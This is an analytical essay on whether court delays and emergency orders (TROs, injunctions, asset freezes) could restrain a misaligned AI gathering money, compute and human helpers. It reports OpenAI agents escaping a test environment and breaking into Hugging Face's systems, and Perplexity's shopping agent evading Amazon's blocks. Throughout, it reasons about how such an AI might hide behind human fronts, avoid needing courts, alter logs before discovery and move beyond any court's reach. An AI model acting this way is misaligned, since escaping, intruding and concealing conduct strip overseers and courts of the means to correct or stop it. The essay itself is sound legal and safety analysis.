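# Court timelines and emergency court orders in a contest between an AI and human institutions

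## What the dispute is about, and the court orders involved

A court order is an instruction from a judge that people and companies must obey or face fines or jail. Most lawsuits take a long time, often years, to produce one. But judges can issue emergency orders within days, sometimes hours. These can forbid an act, freeze a bank account or transfer control of an internet domain name.

Both speeds matter to the study of AI risk. If a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, set out to gather money, computing power and human helpers, it would run into courts and other institutions that work in days, months and years. Courts might slow the AI down or give humans a quick way to stop it. They might also do neither, or even work in the AI's favour.

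### Speed, numbers and calendar time

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI could overpower human institutions without being far cleverer than people. He supposes a system that can do only what a person can do when working remotely from a computer. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trained it could use the same machines to run a great many copies. Using cost estimates by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky estimates that they could run several hundred million copies for about a year each, equivalent to roughly 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and rent more hardware to run more copies.

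In one calendar day, 300 million copies of the AI could do about 800,000 person-years of work. That figure overstates the AI's advantage, since many tasks cannot be split into 300 million pieces, but it suggests how much a two-week delay in court might matter to each side.

Karnofsky estimates the number of AIs, assuming the system arrives around 2036. Fortune (2026) reported a prediction by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that by about 2027 computing clusters will be large enough to run millions of AI instances, each at superhuman speed. That population would be much smaller than Karnofsky's, but its workers would be faster. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), add that even an AI trained only to imitate people could surpass them, because it would combine more knowledge than any one person has with fast search,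 software tools and the ability to copy itself.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that if an AI can improve itself on a timescale that seems fast to humans, strategies that rely on humans reacting to AIs and restraining or punishing them are unlikely to work in the long run. This is the conclusion that bears most directly on law, because court orders are a way of restraining and punishing. His premise is much stronger than Karnofsky's, though, since it requires the AI to become more capable while the humans are still reacting.

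The usual reply is that thinking faster does not speed up the rest of the world. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this case in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. A program can learn chess in a few hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because each round of learning had to happen on real roads, and safety limited how quickly developers could scale up the next one. Factories took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station to become much more productive with electricity, because owners had to rebuild factories and retrain workers. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such limits would apply however fast AI methods improved.

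Amodei accepts part of this. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he proposed asking how much and how quickly extra intelligence helps with a given task, considering what else the task requires. He also thought that intelligence would overcome some constraints in the long run that are hard in the short run. *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, argues for that second point. It says that the boldest adopters set the pace, not the most careful, and cites a study in which 76% of doctors already used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals. It also expects that a laboratory with superintelligent AI could use it to persuade bureaucracies to cut red tape.

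Neither side in this exchange is mainly arguing about a hostile AI in court. Narayanan and Kapoor explain why hospitals, carmakers and regulators adopt new technology slowly, but a misaligned AI that breaks into a server doesn't need anyone to adopt it. The calendar-time reply therefore applies to such an AI only when its next move depends on someone who can make it wait.

Slowness also harms the human side. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, treats speeding up technology as equivalent to slowing down everything that doesn't speed up with it, including institutions with rigid schedules. It describes a thought experiment in which a century of technological change happens in a decade, and likens this to a century at the normal pace in which every human is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. A judge in that position would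 decide fewer cases and have less time to understand each one.

### Two claims about courts

The calendar-time reply, applied to courts, is that litigation slows an AI that needs rulings only courts can give. A court can declare who owns a building, order a customer to pay, or hold a supplier to a contract. An AI that depends on such rulings must wait as long for them as everyone else does, however many copies of it are running.

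Little has been written about this claim. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) comes closest to supporting it, describing AI agents as future "consumers of law". In its example, a start-up founder hands the work to a team of agents. One agent buys market data under a contract, another licenses a patent and signs a non-disclosure agreement, and a third closes a deal with investors. If the data never arrives or the investors demand more shares than they agreed to, the agents may have to sue. The example shows why agents would need courts, but that slow courts would hold them back is a further inference. The agents are also doing ordinary business for a human founder, not trying to seize anything.

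The second claim is that courts give humans a fast way to act against an AI, because a judge can order a stop long before deciding the underlying dispute. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) is the closest treatment and supports the claim only in part. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, accepts that interim orders let courts respond quickly to digital harms. But someone has to notice the injury and have the means to sue, and Perez considers courts and agencies least equipped of all against a catastrophe that unfolds faster than they can act.

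Perez also counted how often courts have stopped AI systems. Two language models from rival laboratories coded about 1,400 entries in a public database of AI incidents, and Perez settled many of the hard cases by hand. In the 1,213 incidents where AI was central to the harm, something interrupted the system 241 times. Court orders accounted for 41 of those interruptions, government agency orders for 58, and companies withdrawing their own systems for 76. This is weak evidence about emergency orders, because the 41 include rulings at the end of ordinary cases, such as a 2020 Italian decision against the algorithm that the delivery company Deliveroo used to rank its riders. Only about a tenth of the 1,213 incidents involved systems that acted over several steps with little supervision, which most resemble the feared case.

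### What the orders are

A lawsuit begins when one party, the claimant, files a complaint against another, the defendant. The two sides gather evidence and argue, and a judge or jury decides. The judgment may award money, settle who owns a piece of property, or order someone to do something.

That last kind of command is an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, which the court enforces with penalties. A judge can grant one at the end of a case, but a claimant who cannot wait that long can ask for a temporary one at the start. When the opponent is fast, temporary injunctions matter most.

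The quickest order is the temporary restraining order, or TRO. A judge can issue a TRO *ex parte*, meaning at one side's request and without first hearing the other. In US federal courts, a TRO issued this way normally lasts no more than 14 days, so that the absent party gets an early chance to answer. Once that party has been given notice, the judge may grant a preliminary injunction, which lasts while the lawsuit goes on.

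At this stage the judge is predicting the outcome of a case that nobody has fully argued, and the prediction can be wrong. Perez recounts the dispute between LinkedIn and hiQ, a company that collected data from LinkedIn's pages with automated software. LinkedIn blocked the software, hiQ won a preliminary injunction against the block, and an appeals court twice upheld the injunction. More than five years after the dispute began, the case ended with a permanent injunction against hiQ, whose software the emergency order had protected.

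An asset freeze, which English courts call a freezing order, forbids a person or company to move or spend property before the court has decided the case. It preserves the property so that there is something to collect if the claimant wins, but gives the claimant nothing in the meantime. Often a bank has to carry out the freeze. A business that can carry out an order against someone else is called an intermediary, and cryptocurrency exchanges, cloud providers and domain name registries can also be intermediaries.

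Contempt is disobedience of a court order, and a judge can punish it with fines or jail. Software can't be jailed, and the law doesn't currently treat it as a person that can own property, so it can't pay a fine. A judge can therefore use contempt against an AI only by penalizing the people and companies that own it, run it or sell it services.

### Three situations

How much an order can achieve depends on whom the court can reach, and three situations cover most of the possibilities.

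In the first, an AI acts through a registered business or a human front. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* describes how AIs might recruit human allies by persuasion, threats or promises, supply them with valuable inventions and ways of making money, and ask them to rent servers and buy property. Karnofsky expects that authorities would find the danger hard to detect and respond to, because the resulting headquarters would officially belong to humans. But a company also has the name, address and bank account that a claimant needs to sue it and a judge needs to freeze its assets.

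In the second situation, a known developer still controls the AI and can switch it off if ordered to. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department directed Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its most capable models. According to Perez, Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone, then restored full access by July 1. The directive was an administrative order, a binding order from a government agency that takes effect without a judge's prior approval, so the episode did not test the courts. The models also did not resist. The episode does show that stopping an AI is much simpler when one identifiable company can switch it off.

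In the third situation, the AI runs on rented or stolen computers and has no known operator. This happened briefly in July 2026, when several hundred OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Perez, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. A lawyer for Hugging Face would have had no defendant to name until OpenAI, a company with an address in San Francisco, was identified as the source. A single system can pass from one situation to another within a week, and a capable AI would presumably try to move toward the one where courts have nobody to address.

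### Six parts of response time

Response time is the time from the start of harmful conduct until an order against it takes effect. It has six parts:

1. Somebody detects the conduct.
2. Investigators identify a target, meaning a person, company, account or machine that an order could bind or affect.
3. Lawyers gather evidence and apply to the court.
4. The judge decides.
5. The claimant notifies whoever must act, which may be the defendant or an intermediary.
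6. That party complies.

A fast judge shortens only the fourth part, the ruling. Suppose, with invented numbers, that detection takes five days, identification four, the application two, and the last three parts one day each. The total is 14 days, and a ruling within an hour would reduce it to a little over 13. Perez likewise argues that when courts issue emergency orders against botnets (networks of hijacked computers), a fast judge cannot remove the time needed to find the threat and work out how to interrupt it, and that harm may continue throughout.

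Detection may well be the hardest part to shorten. Perez describes one failure in which an AI assistant drifts from its task one reasonable step at a time, so that no single step would alarm anybody. In another, an agent sells off an investment portfolio faster than its owner can read the confirmations, and the damage is complete before the second part begins. A capable system might also tamper with the evidence lawyers need for the third part.

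A claimant can sometimes get a court order without first identifying the defendant. In *AMP v Persons Unknown* (2011), the English High Court granted an injunction against unidentified people to stop them spreading intimate pictures from the claimant's missing phone. Somebody still has to find a person or business that will act on such an order.

Complying with an order can take longer than all the steps before it. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, a 2025 US law, lets people who appear in intimate images published without their consent demand removal directly from online platforms, without applying to a court or waiting for a judge's decision. Platforms still have up to 48 hours to act. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered the photo company Everalbum to delete face-recognition models it had built from users' pictures, and gave it ninety days. The Commission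 then relied on Everalbum's own sworn statement that the models were gone. When software copies itself, the same system may keep running elsewhere even after one company honestly complies.

The six parts slow defenders only when they need a judge. Hugging Face needed no permission to remove intruders from its own machines, and a developer needs none to shut down its own model. But a victim who wants a foreign hosting company to disconnect a server may get nowhere without a court order. An AI that wants clear title to a data centre, or payment from a customer who refuses, must also wait for the courts like any other litigant. An AI that relies on stolen passwords has no case pending, so court delays don't affect it. Whether slow courts favour the humans therefore depends on which side needs them more often, and for what.

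## How long an ordinary lawsuit takes, and who gains from the delay

At most stages of a lawsuit, the claimant waits for a judge or an opponent to act. The deadlines below come from the US federal court rules. English courts follow a broadly similar sequence.

### From complaint to collection

A claimant can write and file a complaint in a day. Under the federal rules, it then has 90 days to serve the defendant, which means formally delivering the papers. Serving a company with an American address may take an afternoon. Serving one abroad often means sending the request through a foreign government under a treaty, which can take months. The defendant has 21 days to respond after being served, or 60 days if it agreed to waive formal service.

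Many defendants respond with a motion to dismiss, arguing that the claimant would have no right to a remedy even if every fact in the complaint were true. The lawyers usually need a few weeks to exchange written arguments, but the judge has no firm deadline for ruling on the motion. U.S. Courts' *CJRA Appendix A*, which lists each federal judge's backlog by name, shows that 9,593 motions of all kinds had been waiting more than six months for a decision as of March 31, 2026.

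If the case continues, the two sides exchange evidence in a stage American lawyers call discovery. Each side can demand documents and data from the other, which normally has 30 days to reply, and can question up to ten witnesses under oath for up to seven hours each. The two sides argue about what is relevant and what is private, and each dispute may need its own ruling. An AI would probably save the most time at this stage, because there may be millions of documents to read and sort, but it couldn't make an opponent hand them over sooner.

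After discovery, either side can ask for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial because the important facts are not in dispute. If the judge refuses, the parties wait for a trial date, and the wait may be far longer than the trial. A judge, a courtroom and two teams of lawyers all have to be free in the same week. *Google Gets Gannett, Daily Mail Ad Tech Trial Delayed* (Koenig, 2026) reports that a New York judge moved a trial against Google from April to October 2027 because Google's lawyers had other commitments.

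The loser normally has 30 days to appeal. A federal appeal typically takes about nine or ten months, and the appeals court may send the case back to the trial court for more proceedings. A final judgment doesn't transfer any money by itself. The winner has to find the loser's property and get a bank or a court officer to take it. Federal rules bar collection for the first 30 days after judgment, and a loser who posts a bond can usually delay collection until the appeal is over.

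### The official figures

In the year to September 30, 2025, the median civil case in the US federal courts took 15.6 months from filing to closing, according to U.S. Courts' *Table C-5*. One district, northern Florida, skewed that figure upward by closing 148,428 of the 355,243 cases, with a median of 47.7 months. Most of that district's cases were probably claims from the mass litigation over 3M's military earplugs. In other districts, the median was often between five and ten months. *Table C-5* for the year to March 2015 gives a national median of 8.6 months.

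In the 2025 figures, only 1,462 cases, about 0.4% of the total, reached a trial, and their median time was 30.7 months. The 2015 table has 2,562 such cases and a median of 25.2 months, so fewer cases now reach a trial, and those that do take longer. U.S. Courts' *Table T-3*, which counts a slightly different set of cases, gives 34.8 months from filing to the start of a trial, or 37.0 months for a jury trial.

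U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Court — Judicial Caseload Profile* counts 125,478 civil cases that were more than three years old in June 2026, 26.2% of the total. The list of judges' backlogs gives a lower number, 85,476, for March 2026.

In England and Wales, the median claim above the small-claims level took 55.9 weeks to reach trial in April to June 2026, more than six weeks less than a year before, according to Ministry of Justice figures reported by the Law Gazette. The median small claim took 41 weeks. A minority of cases take much longer, which raises the mean above the median. In the first quarter of 2026, the median small claim took 37.6 weeks while the mean was over 46, according to Legal Futures' *County court delays continue to fall, figures show*.

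| Court | Cases | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| US federal courts | All civil cases, filing to closing | 15.6 months |
| US federal courts | Cases that ended at trial | 30.7 months |
| Nevada (federal) | Cases that ended at trial | 62.0 months |
| Southern New York, including Manhattan (federal) | Cases that ended at trial | 51.7 months |
| Southern Florida (federal) | Cases that ended at trial | 17.1 months |
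| England and Wales | Larger claims, issue to trial | 55.9 weeks (about 13 months) |
| England and Wales | Small claims, issue to trial | 41 weeks (about 9 months) |

A typical claimant's wait is shorter than these trial figures. Courts in England and Wales issued 368,000 judgments in the same quarter, and 94% were default judgments, which a claimant wins because the defendant did not respond. Only 12,000 claims went to trial. An AI suing people who never respond would not wait 56 weeks. In the US, most claimants settle or drop out long before trial, but the expected wait still affects how much they can get, because a defendant who can hold out for two and a half years has less reason to pay in full.

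Some countries are much slower. For *Doing Business 2020*, the World Bank asked local lawyers and other specialists how long a standard commercial dispute would take from filing to payment. They estimated 1,445 days for India, just under four years, and 437 days for the United Kingdom. These figures are old and only estimates, and the Bank ended the series in 2021 after finding irregularities in the data for several other countries, but they are still useful for a rough comparison.

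*Twitter v. Musk* is at the other extreme. Twitter sued Elon Musk on July 12, 2022, to make him complete his $44 billion purchase of the company. It sued in Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears business disputes without a jury, and asked for a trial in September. Musk wanted one the following February. On July 19 the court's chief judge, Kathaleen McCormick, ordered a five-day trial in October, and she later set it to start on October 17, 97 days after the complaint. In early October Musk offered to go ahead at the original price, McCormick paused the case, and the sale closed on October 27 without a trial.

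McCormick hurried because delay threatened to harm Twitter, and few claimants can argue that as convincingly as a company with a signed merger agreement and a buyer trying to back out. But the case shows a court can bring a very large dispute nearly to trial in about three months when a judge decides to. Some courts are also routinely fast. Tata (2026), in *2 'Rocket Dockets' And The Rules That Propel Them*, put the 2025 median at 16.4 months in southern Florida and 17.9 in eastern Virginia, on a slightly different measure from the official one. A claimant who can choose where to sue can therefore save more time that way than by writing faster.

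### What faster thinking saves

Suppose a project needs W days of waiting for other people and C days of thinking. A system that thinks s times as fast as a person finishes it in

W + C/s days.

With W = 700, C = 30 and s = 50, the total falls by about 4%, from 730 days to 700.6. Even an infinitely fast system would need 700 days. Speeding up one part of a job can never save more time than that part took, a limit programmers know as Amdahl's law. Extra copies of the system don't shorten the 700 days either, because they can only share out the thinking.

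The result depends almost entirely on how W compares with C. On the *Twitter v. Musk* timetable, with W = 97 and the same 30 days of thinking, the total falls by 23%, from 127 days to 97.6. A project that needs no court and only two days of waiting finishes about twelve times sooner, in 2.6 days instead of 32. This fits the view in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that AI will affect different sectors on different timescales. The difference also gives a fast system a strong reason to choose projects that don't need a judge.

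The formula describes one project at a time. An AI could file a hundred suits on the same day and, if the courts could handle them all at once, have a hundred rulings 700 days later. Delay holds back plans whose steps depend on one another. If an AI needs three rulings and can't start each suit until the previous one is decided, then however fast it thinks, it waits 2,100 days.

The AI can work on other things while it waits for a ruling. At fifty times human speed, each copy can do about 96 years' worth of human thinking in 700 days. The delay is a serious problem for the AI only if the rest of its plan depends on the ruling.

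### *New York Times v. OpenAI*

The best-documented example of delay in an AI case is a lawsuit between human organizations. On December 27, 2023, the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in Manhattan, claiming that they had copied its articles without permission and used them to build products such as ChatGPT. The companies' main defense is fair use, a rule of US copyright law that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Judges applying it consider, among other things, the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original.

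The Fashion Law's *New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation, et al* gives the filing dates from the first fifteen months of the case. OpenAI moved to dismiss on February 26, 2024. The Times replied two weeks later, and Microsoft filed its last brief on March 25. The judge issued an opinion more than a year later, on April 4, 2025, dismissing some claims but leaving the main ones in place. The lawyers' four weeks of argument are C in the formula, and the following year is W.

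That same month about a dozen similar suits were consolidated before one judge, Sidney Stein, and the dispute over evidence grew. According to OpenAI's own account, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, the Times asked in May 2025 for 1.4 billion private ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI eventually complied with an order to give access to 20 million, after removing identifying details. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that in March 2026 a magistrate judge, who handles such disputes for Stein, ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million output logs and parts of its president's journal. She was still ruling on evidence in late May, when Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Testimony From Musk Case in Copyright Suits* (2026) described an order for testimony from another trial.

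Courts log each filing and ruling as a numbered docket entry. By May 2026 the Times case had more than 1,300 entries, Daniel Wilf-Townsend noted in *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI* (2026). Wilf-Townsend, who teaches law at Georgetown University, thought the case was still far from resolved.

The case has moved slowly since then. All three parties asked for summary judgment on September 4, and OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) is entry 1,496 on the Times's docket. The deadline for the final briefs had already slipped from October 16 to November 6, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Summary judgment briefing gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit* (2026). On November 6, Stein accepted 56 briefs from outside groups and individuals. Hendrix's *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (2026)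 links to entries numbered above 2,460 on the combined docket. Stein had not yet decided whether the training was fair use when Hendrix wrote on November 11. Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) forecast a ruling within months and a possible trial in 2027.

By then the case had lasted more than 34 months, which is longer than the national median for a case that ends at trial but not unusually slow for Manhattan. At the Manhattan court's median of 51.7 months, a case filed in December 2023 would end in the spring of 2028.

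Another suit against OpenAI is moving faster. Musk's companies X Corp and xAI filed an antitrust claim in Texas on August 25, 2025, and the judge has set a three- or four-day trial for March 15, 2027, according to Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026). That is less than 19 months after filing, even with a recent 60-day postponement. The comparison overstates the Texas court's speed, because it has one dispute to try while Stein has a dozen combined suits.

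Wilf-Townsend compares the pace of the Times case with the AI industry's growth. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $4 billion to $9 billion in the second half of 2025, then to nearly $20 billion in the first three months of 2026. In early 2026, the Times docket went from entry 1,082, a request for Microsoft's output logs, to entry 1,266, a letter about the questioning of an expert. Anthropic is not a defendant in the case, and the number of docket entries doesn't show how far the case has advanced. Still, Anthropic's revenue grew almost fivefold in nine months, less time than Stein took to decide the motion to dismiss.

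### Whether delay changes the outcome

Wilf-Townsend thinks the wait has already affected who will win. While a legal question stays open, companies keep building, and customers and investors come to depend on what they have built, which lawyers call reliance. He estimates that the investment Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have planned for 2026 would rank as the world's 25th largest economy if it were a country's output. He thinks most of the important legal questions about AI are close enough that a judge could write a plausible opinion either way. He argues that a judge facing such a question will find it very hard to choose the answer that wrecks an industry.

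The potential damages in the Times case are large enough to make a judge cautious. The publishers claim infringement of 10.8 million works (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*), and US law normally sets a minimum of $750 per work if the owner chooses statutory damages. If every work counted separately, the minimum would be $8.1 billion. The figure could be far lower, since a court may treat a collection of articles as one work.

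His main evidence from decided cases is *Bartz v. Anthropic*, which led to a $1.5 billion settlement. The judge found Anthropic potentially liable for pirating books, but held that training on books was fair use. That ruling fits the reliance argument, but the judge may simply have thought the law favoured training. An earlier Delaware case also fits. In February 2025 a judge ruled against Ross Intelligence, which had trained a search tool on a competitor's legal summaries. Ross had shut down years before, so nobody relied on it. But Ross had also copied the summaries to compete directly with their owner, which weakens a fair-use defence whatever the company's size.

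The Justice Department's brief for OpenAI openly appeals to reliance on AI. According to Boston 25 News' *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case*, the department told the court that a ruling for the publishers would hinder "American prosperity and economic mobility" and pointed to uses of AI in national security. These points would have carried less weight in 2023, when fewer people used the technology. The brief also makes an ordinary fair-use argument, and nobody outside the court can tell which part will matter to Stein.

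Reliance may not be decisive. Wilf-Townsend himself mentions recent jury verdicts against Meta and Google over harm from social media, which far more people depend on than on any chatbot. A judge worried about wrecking an industry can also find infringement and award money without ordering a model deleted. In that case, reliance might limit the remedy more than it affects the finding of infringement.

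Delay has also helped the Times. The long fight over evidence produced internal messages that the publishers would not have had in 2024. Digiday's *Paywall violation ‘eviscerates’ fair use defense* reports that the head of ChatGPT wrote in one of them that OpenAI's products "are largely substitutive, period", which bears directly on market harm. Some of the lawyers Digiday interviewed thought the documents would be devastating for the defence, while others thought them damaging but not decisive. If Stein rules for the Times on training itself, Wilf-Townsend's prediction will have failed in the case he uses most. A ruling for OpenAI would be weaker evidence about the prediction, because OpenAI might have won in 2024 too.

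He concedes that nobody can tell in advance whom slow courts will favour. In copyright, delay has let AI companies carry on. In health care, uncertainty about who pays for a mistake may keep hospitals and other companies from using AI at all. When the Department of Defense labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, Anthropic needed a quick ruling. It got a preliminary injunction, the main exception to the delays described here. If the judge had refused, the label could have stayed in place for years.

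### Claimants, defendants and possession

Wilf-Townsend is right about the law as a whole, but it is often easier to see who gains from delay in a single dispute. Delay favours whoever already has what the parties are fighting over, usually the defendant. In Anthropic's case it favoured the government, because the label took effect before any judge had considered it.

Delay restrains an AI acting through a company when it is the claimant and needs a judgment to get something it lacks. The faster it could have used the money or property, the more the wait costs. A claimant able to double its capital every year would have turned $10 million into about $59 million in the 30.7 months that a federal case typically takes to end at trial. But a system that understood this would try not to depend on courts. It could demand payment in advance or accept a poor settlement. Slow courts would then raise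 its costs without stopping its business, and the increase might be small if most of its customers pay on time.

The same delay protects an AI when it is the defendant. OpenAI has kept training and selling models throughout the Times case, which it is entitled to do unless a judge orders otherwise. A misaligned AI behind a company could also keep operating during a lawsuit, while gathering customers, staff and investors who would suffer if a court closed the business. Their reliance on the business would then protect the AI, though they might not know it was misaligned. The AI would have to operate openly and usefully to gain this protection, so one running on stolen computers would not have it.

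A defendant's risk also grows as a lawsuit goes on, because discovery can force a company to hand over its records. An order like the one for 88 million output logs might expose conduct that a misaligned AI needed to hide. But in the Times case, that order came more than two years after the complaint. With that much notice, an AI might have altered the logs by then, or might no longer need the company.

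Claimants who sue too late can lose outright. Infobae reported that in May 2026 a jury in Oakland took less than two hours to find that Musk had waited too long to sue OpenAI over its shift towards profit. An AI that concealed harmful conduct for several years might benefit from the same kind of time limit, although for many claims the limit starts to run only when the victim discovers the harm or should have discovered it.

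Unsettled law may also restrain the wrong parties. A hospital that doesn't know whether it would be liable for an AI's mistake may wait until the law is clear, because it expects to still be around and have to pay any damages. A misaligned AI doesn't have that reason to wait if it expects to be beyond any court's reach by then.

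## How a court can order a stop within days

Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs temporary restraining orders (TROs) and preliminary injunctions in US federal courts, and most states have a similar rule. A judge can issue a TRO within hours, but it expires sooner than a preliminary injunction.

### From application to appeal

The claimant's lawyers first need sworn evidence of what happened, when, and to which machines or accounts. An AI monitoring tool might detect an intrusion and draft the evidence in minutes, but software can't take an oath, so a human engineer would have to check the draft and sign it under penalty of perjury.

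The lawyers then decide whether to warn the defendant. To get a TRO without notice, they have to show that the claimant will suffer immediate and irreparable harm before the defendant can respond. Irreparable harm is harm that money can't repair later. The lawyers also have to certify in writing what they did to notify the defendant, or why the judge shouldn't require notice. They often argue that a warning would give the defendant time to hide evidence or move money. This argument would be stronger against software that could copy itself elsewhere within minutes.

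The judge reads the papers, perhaps holds a hearing by telephone, and rules. Federal trial courts accept filings at any hour, and a lawyer with a real emergency can usually reach a judge at night or over a weekend. The order must describe in reasonable detail what it forbids. It binds the defendant, the defendant's employees and agents, and anyone working with them who actually knows about the order.

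Under Rule 65, the judge must also require the claimant to post security, in cash or as a bond, to compensate the defendant if the order turns out to be wrong. The federal government is exempt, and judges sometimes set the amount at zero. Suppose a private claimant wanted to switch off a model that earned $20 billion a year, roughly Anthropic's annualized revenue in early 2026. Two weeks of lost sales would come to about $770 million. Few claimants could post that much, although a judge might well accept less.

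The judge can extend a TRO issued without notice beyond its first 14 days, for a similar period with good reason or for longer if the opponent agrees. The opponent can ask the judge to lift the TRO on two days' notice, or less if the judge allows. The court must hold a preliminary injunction hearing as early as possible, ahead of nearly everything else on the judge's calendar.

The losing side can appeal a preliminary injunction without waiting for the lawsuit to end. It usually can't appeal a TRO, which would often expire before an appeals court could consider it. A defendant who appeals can ask for a stay, which suspends the injunction during the appeal.

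In England, a High Court duty judge hears urgent applications outside office hours. A barrister telephones the Royal Courts of Justice, the staff contact the judge's clerk, and the judge can hear the application and make an order over the phone. The applicant normally promises to file the papers promptly and to compensate the defendant if the order proves wrong. An applicant who has not notified the defendant must also tell the judge about facts that help the defendant.

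### What the claimant has to prove

The federal test comes from *Winter v. NRDC* (2008). Environmental groups wanted to restrict the US Navy's use of sonar in training off southern California, because the noise can harm whales. The lower courts had accepted that a possibility of irreparable harm could be enough. The Supreme Court disagreed and lifted the restrictions the Navy had challenged. A claimant now has to show that:

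1. it will probably win the case;
2. it will probably suffer irreparable harm without the injunction;
3. the balance of hardship between the two sides favours it;
4. an injunction would serve the public interest.

Some appeals courts relax the first requirement. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, accepts serious questions about who should win if the balance of hardship tips sharply towards the claimant, but it still requires probable irreparable harm. English judges start from a lower threshold. Under *American Cyanamid v Ethicon* (1975), they generally ask whether there is a serious question to be tried, whether money would be adequate compensation, and which course would cause less injustice.

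The second requirement in *Winter* makes it hard to stop an AI because of a modest chance of an enormous disaster. WPTV (2026), a Florida television station, described a motion against OpenAI that cites alarming statements from people in the industry. One Anthropic employee put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Under *Winter*, that counts as a possible harm rather than a likely one, and it is spread over ten years, though many people would consider it more than enough reason to stop. A judge could weigh the size of the disaster when comparing hardships, but only after finding that some irreparable harm was likely. Lawyers would do better to start with smaller harm that is already happening, such as break-ins at other companies.

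In *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024), the Supreme Court applied the same test to a government agency. Starbucks had fired seven workers who were trying to unionize a Memphis café. An official of the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces US labour law, asked a federal judge to order Starbucks to reinstate them while the Board handled their case. The judge did so under an easier test, which mainly required reasonable cause to believe that Starbucks had broken the law. The Supreme Court held that judges must use the four traditional requirements unless Congress has clearly replaced them.

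Congress has relaxed the usual requirements for a preliminary injunction for some agencies. The Federal Trade Commission can get one if the order would serve the public interest, taking into account the equities and the Commission's chance of winning. The statute doesn't mention irreparable harm, and the Commission doesn't have to post security. Companies have argued that under *Starbucks* the Commission must prove irreparable harm too, but at least some trial judges have rejected the argument. State governments rely on their own statutes, which *Starbucks* does not control.

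### How quickly judges rule

U.S. Courts publishes median times for whole lawsuits but apparently not for emergency applications, and nobody seems to have measured how long those take across a proper sample. The table below lists selected cases with known dates. Most were widely publicized, so they show how quickly courts can act rather than how quickly they usually do.

| Case | What the applicant wanted | Application to ruling | Result |
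|---|---|---|---|
| *J.G.G. v. Trump* (2025) | Stop the deportation of five Venezuelan men | Same day | Granted before the government had answered |
| Hope Florida appeal (2026) | Ban publication of a grand jury report | Same day | Refused |
| Republican Party of Florida's suit (2026) | Ban a political advertisement without a hearing | 3½ days | Refused |
| *TikTok v. Trump* (2020) | Keep the app available for download | 4 days | Granted |
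| *Parler v. Amazon Web Services* (2021) | Restore a social network's web hosting | 10 days | Refused |
| *McKinney v. Starbucks* (2022) | Reinstate seven workers | About 100 days | Granted, later vacated |
| *Amazon v. Perplexity* (2025–26) | Bar an AI shopping agent | 125 days | Granted, later vacated |

The two Florida requests began on Friday, October 16, 2026. A state appeals court had ordered the erasure of a grand jury report on money that passed through the nonprofit Hope Florida Foundation, and officials named in the report also asked the court to ban its publication. The court refused that day, according to WLRN's *Appeals court denied Hope Florida publication ban, opens second leak probe* (2026). At 11:36 that night, the Republican Party of Florida asked a trial court in Highlands County to ban a Democratic advertisement about the report.

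The first Highlands judge withdrew from the case to avoid any doubt about her impartiality. Her replacement, Peter Estrada, ruled just after noon on Tuesday. He refused to act without hearing the Democrats and told the Republicans to "serve the defendants and coordinate a hearing", as WLRN's *Florida GOP sues to block Democratic ad, but judge declines immediate ban* (2026) reported. The county court had changed judges and ruled in three and a half days, including a weekend, but the ruling sent the Republicans back to the slower procedure.

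A court can also decide a contested application quickly. In the TikTok case, a government ban on new downloads was due to start at midnight on a Sunday. The judge heard both sides that morning and blocked the ban that evening. Parler was already offline and TikTok faced restrictions within days, so the judges could see what harm another week's delay would do. The Starbucks workers, by contrast, had lost their jobs three months before the Board's official went to court.

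### *Amazon v. Perplexity*

The most developed attempt to use an injunction against an AI agent took longer than any of these. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a web browser called Comet with an assistant that can shop for its users. The assistant takes screenshots of the page in the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site.

Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it didn't allow such agents in its store. Browsers normally identify themselves to websites with a short label called a user-agent string. According to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the law firm Ropes & Gray's account of the case, Perplexity declined to use a string that would have let Amazon recognize and block the assistant. Amazon tried technical blocks and a letter demanding that Perplexity stop, but neither worked.

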